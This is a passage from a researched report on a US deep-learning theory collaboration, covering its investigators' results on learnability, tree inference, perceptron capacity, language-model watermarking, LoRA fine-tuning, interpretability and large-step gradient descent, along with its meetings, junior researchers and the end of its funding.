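Daniely earned his doctorate at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, worked at Google and returned to the university, where he is a professor of computer science. Before 2020 he was known for proving that some learning problems are hard for every efficient algorithm. In 2014, he, Nati Linial and Shai Shalev-Shwartz showed how to derive such results from the assumption that random logic problems are hard to solve.

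In 2020, shortly before the award, Daniely and Eran Malach found a setting in which gradient descent can learn products such as g. They assumed an odd number of relevant inputs and changed the training data so that all inputs are random in half of the examples, and the relevant inputs all have the same sign in the other half. The product of an odd number of equal signs is that sign, so every relevant input matches the label in the second half. Each relevant input therefore has a correlation of 1/2 with the label, while the irrelevant ones have none. Daniely and Malach proved that a two-layer network can learn from this difference, but linear methods cannot efficiently. Their analysis assumes unlimited data, as Abbe and colleagues noted in 2022.

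In 2023, during the award, Daniely, Srebro and Gal Vardi followed with a negative result on whether an efficient algorithm can learn to predict the labels that an unknown network gives to data. Earlier work had shown that this is possible for two-layer networks if the inputs are Gaussian and the weights are not degenerate, which roughly means that no unit duplicates a combination of others. Daniely, Srebro and Vardi proved that these conditions are not enough for three-layer networks. The problem stays hard even after small random changes to the weights, so the difficulty does not depend on a few specially chosen networks.

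The proof assumes that local pseudorandom generators exist. These functions stretch a short random string into a longer one that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from true randomness, even though each output bit depends on only a few input bits. An efficient learner for three-layer networks could distinguish them, because it could predict the generator's output but not random bits. The theorem applies to every efficient algorithm, including gradient descent. Since training often works in practice, real problems must have some helpful structure beyond Gaussian inputs and ordinary weights.

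### Elchanan Mossel

Mossel earned his doctorate at the Hebrew University, taught at Berkeley and the University of Pennsylvania, and moved in 2016 to MIT, where he is a professor of mathematics. Before 2020 he was known for work on how noise affects voting rules and other logical functions, and on reconstructing evolutionary trees.

In his abstract for the Simons Foundation's *2024 Mathematical and Scientific Foundations of Deep Learning Annual Meeting*, Mossel set four conditions for a theory of why depth helps. The data should have a natural model, and there should be an efficient way to draw conclusions from them. Drawing those conclusions should require depth or some other form of complexity, and an algorithm should be able to learn the procedure efficiently from data. He thought the third condition was perhaps the hardest, because theorists struggle to prove that any explicit problem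 needs depth.

He tried these conditions on signals passed down a tree. The root holds +1 or −1, each node copies its parent's value with a small chance of error, and an observer who sees only the bottom row has to guess the root. Evolution works somewhat like this, with living species at the bottom. The best method, belief propagation, works upwards. If a node's two children have expected values m₁ and m₂ given the data below them, the node's own expected value is

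m = (θm₁ + θm₂) / (1 + θ²m₁m₂),

where θ is 1 minus twice the chance of a copying error. Suppose that chance is 10 percent, so θ = 0.8, and the four values in the bottom row are +1, +1, +1 and −1. The first pair gives 1.6/1.64 = 0.98, and the second pair cancels to 0. The root's expected value is then 0.8 × 0.98 = 0.78, which means it is +1 with a probability of 89 percent. Each level of the tree takes one round of calculation, much like a layer of a network.

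A shallow network might still be able to take a shortcut. In 2019, before the award, Mossel, Ankur Moitra and Colin Sandon constructed a tree model with 16 possible values for which guessing the root better than chance is as hard as any problem in NC¹, the class of problems that circuits of logarithmic depth can solve. If fixed-depth circuits are weaker than logarithmic-depth ones, as complexity theorists generally believe, a reasonably sized network with a fixed number of layers cannot do this for trees of every size. During the award, Frederic Koehler and Mossel found tree models in which a simple algorithm recovers information about the root but no polynomial of moderate degree can. Their algorithm also works when the tree is unknown, which is relevant to the fourth condition, although the algorithm is not gradient descent on a deep network.

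Moitra, Mossel and Sandon also showed that depth is not always necessary even on trees, since fixed-depth circuits can nearly match the best method in some cases where the signal is strong enough. The benefit of depth is clearest when the noise is too strong for simple counting, and it is not known how much real data resembles such a tree.

### Nike Sun

Sun earned her doctorate in statistics at Stanford, taught at Berkeley and moved to MIT in 2018, where she is a professor of mathematics. Before 2020 she was best known for a proof, with Jian Ding and Allan Sly, of exactly how many constraints a large random logic formula can have before it stops having a solution, provided that each constraint involves enough variables.

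A similar question arises for the Ising perceptron, a single artificial neuron with N weights, each of which must be +1 or −1. It outputs the sign of the weighted sum of its inputs, and it stores a pattern if this output matches the pattern's required label. Its capacity is the number of random patterns it can store, and corresponds to the interpolation threshold that Montanari studied in larger networks.

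The weights have 2^N possible settings, and each has an even chance of labeling a random pattern correctly. On average, 2^(N−M) settings label all M patterns correctly, so the capacity cannot be much more than N. The true limit is lower. For N = 1,000 and M = 900, usually no setting works, even though the average is 2^100, because a few sets of patterns with enormous numbers of solutions inflate the average.

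In 1989 the physicists Werner Krauth and Marc Mézard predicted, without proof, a capacity of about 0.833N, or 833 patterns in this example. Ding and Sun proved in 2018, two years before the award, that the neuron can store this many with a probability that does not shrink to zero as N grows. Their proof depends on a numerical condition about an explicit function. Brice Huang of MIT proved the matching upper limit in 2024 under a similar condition, and spoke about it at the Collaboration's meeting that May, according to its *MoDL Collaboration Meeting 2024*.

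During the award period, Shuta Nakajima and Sun proved that the change from storable to unstorable is abrupt for a family of such neurons. None of these results gives a practical way to find the weights, and checking all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ settings is impossible. At the same meeting, Kangjie Zhou gave a talk on new algorithms for finding the weights.

### Roman Vershynin

Vershynin earned his doctorate at the University of Missouri and taught at the University of California, Davis, and the University of Michigan before joining UC Irvine, where he is a professor of mathematics. Before 2020 he was known for work on random matrices and for his textbook *High-Dimensional Probability*.

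This field studies random objects with many coordinates, which are often surprisingly predictable. For example, a vector of 10,000 independent standard Gaussian numbers almost always has a length between 98 and 102, because the small variations in its coordinates largely cancel out. Similar cancellation helps researchers analyse training. Each step of gradient descent on a random example combines a predictable average movement with a random error. Over t steps, the total average movement can grow in proportion to t, while the total error typically grows only in proportion to √t. Yan Shuo Tan and Vershynin used this split in 2019 to study how to recover a signal from measurements whose signs are missing, and Abbe and colleagues used a similar one in their 2023 proof about leap complexity.

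Vershynin's work with Pedro Abdalla of UC Irvine, which Abdalla presented at the 2025 annual meeting, applies probability to watermarking. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that lets its owner recognize text from a particular language model. Abdalla and Vershynin build it from mixtures of probability distributions. In a simplified example, a model is equally likely to choose either of two words, and a secret coin toss changes these odds to 90 to 10 in favour of one of them. Anyone who does not know the toss still sees each word half the time, so the quality of the text does not suffer. The owner knows which word each toss favoured. Over 100 such choices, human text will match about 50 tosses and watermarked text about 90.

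Short texts are hard to mark, as are texts in which the model's next word is almost fully predictable, because they leave little room to hide anything. Abdalla and Vershynin also described a more robust approach that uses statistical-to-computational gaps, which occur when the data contain enough information to find a pattern but no known efficient algorithm can find it.

### Bin Yu

Yu studied mathematics at Peking University, earned a doctorate in statistics at Berkeley in 1990 and has been on the faculty there since 1993, apart from a period at Bell Labs. By 2020 she was well known for work on interpretable machine learning and for "veridical data science", a framework in which researchers check whether their conclusions predict new data and still hold after reasonable changes to the analysis.

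She holds theory to a similar standard. In a 2024 talk for the Simons Foundation, she presented joint work with Nikhil Ghosh and Soufiane Hayou that uses the mathematics of infinitely wide networks to improve low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular way to fine-tune a trained model for a new task. LoRA leaves each large weight matrix W unchanged and adds a product BA of two thin matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the thin side has length 8, training changes about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

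People usually trained A and B with the same learning rate, or step size. Yu and her co-authors showed that this is inefficient in large models. Each output of A is a sum of 4,096 terms, so small changes to its entries have a large combined effect and A needs small steps. B learns too slowly with those steps because each of its outputs is a sum of only eight terms. In their experiments, giving B a much larger learning rate improved performance by a modest 1 to 2 percent and made fine-tuning up to about twice as fast, with the same amount of computation. They also found that starting with A random and B at zero generally works better than the reverse. Few of the Collaboration's theoretical results led so directly to advice engineers can use.

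At the 2025 meeting, Yu turned to interactions, in which several parts of an input or a model jointly affect the output. In the phrase "not bad", each word alone sounds negative, but the pair is mildly positive. A method that scores words one at a time misses this, but a 1,000-word text has almost 500,000 pairs to check. The Spectral Explainer (SPEX) hides different sets of words and records how the model's output changes. It then expresses the output as a sum of products of +1s and −1s, like Abbé's logical functions, and uses techniques from error-correcting codes to find the few products that matter.

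Yu and her co-authors tested SPEX for faithfulness, or how well the explanation reproduces the model's output when other words are hidden. On long inputs, SPEX scored up to 20 percent higher than methods that score words separately. A later version, ProxySPEX, needs about a tenth as many runs of the model. It relies on the observation that when a large group of words matters, smaller groups within it usually matter too. This resembles the staircase structure that makes some of Abbé's functions easy to learn.

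Contextual Decomposition for Transformers (CD-T) splits each value inside the model into the part that comes from a chosen component and the part that comes from everything else, then follows both through the layers to identify the circuit, or group of components, that performs a task. On three small tasks whose circuits researchers had already mapped by hand, CD-T averaged 97 percent on a measure of agreement with those maps, where chance would give 50 percent. It took seconds, compared with hours for earlier methods. Because the hand-made maps may be incomplete, Yu's team also checked that the circuits could reproduce the full model's behaviour on these tasks.

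## Postdocs, students, meetings and the end of the award

Many of the papers above have a student or postdoc as first author. The call from the NSF and the Simons Foundation required each team to involve students or recent doctoral graduates in its research. In its plan, which the Simons Foundation published, the Collaboration promised an annual summer school and research workshops open to the public, in addition to the central postdoc programme and the visits between institutions.

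### The promises and what came of them

Jingfeng Wu can be confidently identified as one of the Collaboration's postdocs. Wu joined the Simons Institute in Berkeley in August 2023, after a doctorate at Johns Hopkins. Wu claims membership of the Collaboration on a personal homepage and names Bartlett and Yu as hosts. It is unclear how many other postdocs there were, or to what extent the group chose them centrally.

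Spencer Frei, who works on overfitting and implicit regularization, spent September and October 2022 at EPFL as Abbé's guest. That autumn Frei also announced a paper with Bartlett, Srebro, Gal Vardi and Wei Hu on implicit regularization in neural networks. The plan described this kind of exchange, although the Collaboration may not have paid for the trip.

There is less evidence for an annual summer school. Frei helped organize a Deep Learning Theory Summer School and Workshop at the Simons Institute in summer 2022. Its subject and location match the plan, but it is unclear whether the Collaboration sponsored it. The institute held another deep learning theory workshop in February 2025, with Bartlett among the hosts and Wu among the organizers. Unless there were other schools, the group fell well short of one a year.

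The Collaboration held workshops that outsiders could join. Its 2023 meeting in Chicago had external speakers and allowed remote participation, and its 2024 meeting in San Diego had an online registration form.

### The annual meetings in New York

Every autumn from 2021 to 2025, the Collaboration and THEORINET met for two days at the Simons Foundation. The first meeting began on 30 September 2021 and the fifth on 25 September 2025. The call required all senior members to attend, and the foundation paid the costs directly. Bartlett and Vidal organized the meetings, and Stacey Levine of the NSF joined them as an organizer in 2025. Researchers from the NSF's successor programme also took part.

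These meetings were less open than the Collaboration's own. In 2023, the Simons Foundation discouraged people from attending without an invitation, though over the years it put videos or slides of many talks online.

Each meeting had eight talks, split about equally between the two teams, and most speakers were senior. In 2023 all eight speakers were investigators on one of the two awards. Discussions at the meetings could influence later work. Soledad Villar of THEORINET recalled in an abstract for the Simons Foundation that NSF officers at the 2023 meeting asked which areas of mathematics machine learning researchers were neglecting, and that the answer "across the board" was algebra. She gave a talk on algebraic methods two years after that meeting.

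A few junior researchers linked to the Collaboration also spoke. In 2021 Gil Kur of MIT presented limits on empirical risk minimization, the method of choosing the function with the lowest training error from a given class. His bounds show that, with randomly drawn inputs, this method can benefit from a simple true function only if the functions close to it are, taken together, nearly as complex as the whole class. According to the Simons Foundation's report on the meeting, benign overfitting can therefore occur only under the same condition.

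Two 2022 talks summarized by the Simons Foundation concerned the limits and costs of training by gradient descent. In one, Elisabetta Cornacchia, who worked with Abbé, presented "initial alignment", a measure of how much an untrained network already has in common with the function it is supposed to learn. If the alignment is negligible, a standard fully connected network cannot learn the function in a reasonable time by gradient descent with added noise.

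Vardi spoke about the side effects of implicit regularization, which may help a network generalize but also make it less safe to use. Because theorists know which solutions training tends to reach in certain networks, they can reconstruct a significant fraction of the training data from a trained network's parameters, which could expose private information. In some settings, the same tendency also provably leads to networks that can be fooled by small changes to the input.

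### The Collaboration's own meetings

Younger people gave the talks at the group's own meetings. Srebro's institute in Chicago hosted one meeting on 23 and 24 May 2023, and Belkin's in San Diego another on 16 and 17 May 2024. Each had nine talks, and none of the eleven investigators gave one.

The Chicago programme, published by the MoDL Collaboration (2023), left plenty of time for conversation, with a poster session, a panel, almost an hour and a half for small groups and open problems, an hour of "research speed dating" and a picnic at the end. The San Diego programme had two poster sessions, a panel and a walk to the beach. People affiliated with the Collaboration could claim up to $300 for travel from the West Coast or $750 from elsewhere in the United States, plus up to $270 a day for hotels and other expenses, according to the Collaboration on the Theoretical Foundations of Deep Learning.

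It is unclear whether the group held similar meetings in other years. The February 2025 workshop in Berkeley may have taken the place of one.

### The junior researchers

The table lists thirteen junior researchers who took part in the meetings or worked with the members. The last column names a member who hosted the researcher, wrote with them or works on a closely related subject.

| Name | Role | Subject | Related member |
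|---|---|---|---|
| Jingfeng Wu | Postdoc in the Collaboration; speaker, 2023 and 2024 | Large step sizes, implicit regularization | Bartlett, Yu |
| Nikhil Ghosh | Speaker, Chicago 2023 | Model size and error; fine-tuning | Yu |
| Lijia Zhou | Speaker, Chicago 2023 | Interpolation beyond linear regression | Srebro |
| Kangjie Zhou | Speaker, Chicago 2023 and San Diego 2024 | Training speed of two-layer networks; Ising perceptron | Bartlett, Sun |
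| Parthe Pandit | Speaker, Chicago 2023 | Feature learning in networks and kernel machines | Belkin |
| Libin Zhu | Speaker, San Diego 2024 | Sudden spikes in training error | Belkin |
| Elisabetta Cornacchia | Speaker, New York 2022 and San Diego 2024 | Learning logical functions | Abbé |
| Theodor Misiakiewicz | Speaker, San Diego 2024 | Difficulty of learning by gradient descent | Abbé |
| Brice Huang | Speaker, San Diego 2024 | Capacity of the Ising perceptron | Sun |
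| Gil Kur | Speaker, New York 2021 | Limits of minimizing the training error | Rakhlin |
| Gal Vardi | Speaker, New York 2022 | Effects of implicit regularization | Daniely, Srebro |
| Spencer Frei | Visitor at EPFL, 2022 | Overfitting, implicit regularization | Abbé, Bartlett |
| Pedro Abdalla | Speaker, New York 2025 | Watermarks for language models | Vershynin |

Only Wu's own statement establishes membership. A place on a programme does not show that the award paid for someone's work. Misiakiewicz and Kangjie Zhou have a stronger link than most because they co-wrote papers that acknowledge the award, but an acknowledgement covers the whole paper and does not show whose salary the award paid.

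Wu was still a postdoc at Berkeley in February 2026, when Georgia Tech's *CSE Faculty Candidate Seminar* (2026) listed a talk by Wu. Misiakiewicz was hosting seminars at Yale by September 2025, and Abdalla was at UC Irvine that month. The others' positions in 2026 are less certain. Some of the group's subjects are now taught in graduate courses. Frei (2024) devoted lectures to benign overfitting and implicit regularization in *Theoretical Foundations of Modern AI*, a course at the University of California, Davis.

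### Jingfeng Wu and large step sizes

Wu's best-known work with the group concerns the step size η in gradient descent. Textbooks advise choosing η small enough for the training error to fall at every step. People who train neural networks often use larger steps, which make the error jump up and down. Researchers call this regime the edge of stability. In *Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Loss* (2024), Wu, Bartlett, Yu and Matus Telgarsky of New York University proved that in a simple model this unstable phase makes training faster. Wu, then finishing the doctorate, and Telgarsky had both spoken at the Chicago meeting nine months earlier, which may have helped bring them together.

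The model is logistic regression, which gives each input x a score w·x and predicts its label y = ±1 from the sign of the score. For n examples, the training error is

L(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ ln(1 + exp(−yᵢ xᵢ·w)).

The theorem assumes that a straight boundary through the origin separates the two classes with margin γ > 0, meaning that some unit vector w\* satisfies y(w\*·x) ≥ γ on every example. It also assumes that no input is longer than 1. Training starts at w = 0, uses all the examples at every step and keeps η constant. A linear classifier can fit separable data perfectly, and extra parameters make the data easier to separate.

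Standard theory guarantees that this error falls steadily if η is below 8, because the safe limit is 2 divided by the largest curvature, which is at most 1/4 here. A single example that the model already classifies correctly with a high score z shows why larger steps might help. Its error and slope are both about e^(−z), so each step raises z by roughly ηe^(−z) if the input has length 1, and e^z grows by about η. After t steps, e^z is about ηt and the error is about 1/(ηt), so doubling the step size halves the error.

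With several examples, a large step can reduce the error on some and increase it on others, so the total error may rise. Wu and colleagues proved that this unstable phase ends. Once the total error is 1/η or less, it falls at every later step. When η is large compared with n, the error reaches that level within a number of steps proportional to η. A larger η therefore prolongs the unstable phase but speeds up the descent that follows. For a run of T steps, the best balance comes from making η proportional to T. The unstable phase then takes at most half of the steps, and the final error is of order 1/T², ignoring logarithms.

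Small steps cannot match this in general. Wu and colleagues constructed a dataset of two examples on which any constant step size small enough that the error never rises leaves an error of at least a constant times 1/T. For T = 1,000, the two rates, 1/T and 1/T², differ by a factor of 1,000.

These figures leave out the constants, however, and the constants are large. With η = γ²T/120, the full guarantee is

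L(w_T) ≤ 480 ln²(γ⁴T²) / (γ⁴T²).

Even with the largest possible margin, γ = 1, the bound is still about 0.09 after T = 1,000 steps, compared with a starting error of 0.69. The theorem also requires T to be at least 120n/γ², so a run of 1,000 steps could use at most eight training examples. The prescribed step size would be 8.3, barely above the classical limit. With γ = 1, the bound drops below 1/T only after about 300,000 steps. The proof therefore establishes an advantage for very long runs. In an experiment on 1,000 images of handwritten 0s and 8s, larger steps led to a lower error once training had settled.

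The main idea of the proof is short. Each step changes the squared distance between w and any fixed point u by

2η ∇L(w)·(u − w) + η²‖∇L(w)‖².

The first term measures progress towards u, and the second measures overshooting. The usual argument controls the second term by keeping η small. Wu and colleagues instead moved u further out by η/(2γ) in the direction of w\*. Since every example has a margin of at least γ, this lowers the first term by at least as much as overshooting adds, whatever η is. However, it also puts u further from the starting point, which weakens the bound on the average error when η is large.

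A low training error does not ensure good predictions on new data. With steps this large, Wu and colleagues could not prove that the final classifier has a good margin, so they relied on more general guarantees for new data. They also could not prove a substantial benefit for stochastic gradient descent, which uses one random example at a time and is closer to how people train large networks. They extended the theorem to two-layer networks, but only in the almost linear regime, and if η grows with T, the network's width must grow at least in proportion to T². Methods that increase the step size during training can be faster still, but plain gradient descent can gain a surprising amount from a period of instability.

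Wu presented the result at the San Diego and New York meetings in 2024. Wu's CV lists later papers on adaptive step sizes, other two-layer networks and logistic regression with a penalty on large weights.

### The end of the award and what followed

The NSF budget period ended on 31 August 2025, according to Grantome. Universities can often get extra time to spend an NSF grant without more money, but it is unclear whether Berkeley got such an extension. The fifth New York meeting took place less than four weeks after the budget period ended and covered the teams' fifth year of work. The Simons Foundation paid for these meetings itself, so the meeting is not evidence that the NSF grant was extended.

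The members kept working together. In September 2025 Wu, Bartlett and Yu released a paper with Jason Lee and Sham Kakade that compares implicit with explicit regularization in linear regression. It is unclear whether the award supported this paper, or whether any paper from after August 2025 acknowledges the award. Such acknowledgements would not be surprising, because research often comes out well after its funding ends. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a book based largely on research by Yi Ma's group, came out almost a year after the Collaboration's recorded end date and acknowledges THEORINET's NSF grant.

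The NSF moved to broader and looser forms of support. After the 2021 competition that replaced the joint call, it sent researchers a letter inviting proposals on the foundations of deep learning and related areas. It asked for teams that added social, behavioural and economic scientists to the original disciplines. It has since archived both the competition and the letter.

In August 2025, the last month of the Collaboration's budget period, the Simons Foundation launched the Simons Collaboration on the Physics of Learning and Neural Computation under Surya Ganguli of Stanford. According to Harvard's *Simons Collaboration on the Physics of Learning and Neural Computation* (2025), the new collaboration's members treat AI "as a complex physical system". They hope to use physics, mathematics and neuroscience to explain how large networks learn, reason and imagine.

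The new group is separate from the old one and is not a renewal. None of its seventeen members was among the Collaboration's eleven investigators, although Stanford and EPFL have people in both. The Simons Foundation supports such groups with up to $2 million a year for four years and may extend this for three more. The joint programme had the same annual ceiling, but the NSF provided half.

Berkeley still trains people in the field. Imbue's *learning mechanics*, from April 2026, introduces Daniel Kunin as a postdoc there, hosted by Bartlett and the physicist Mike DeWeese. Kunin earned a doctorate at Stanford under Ganguli.
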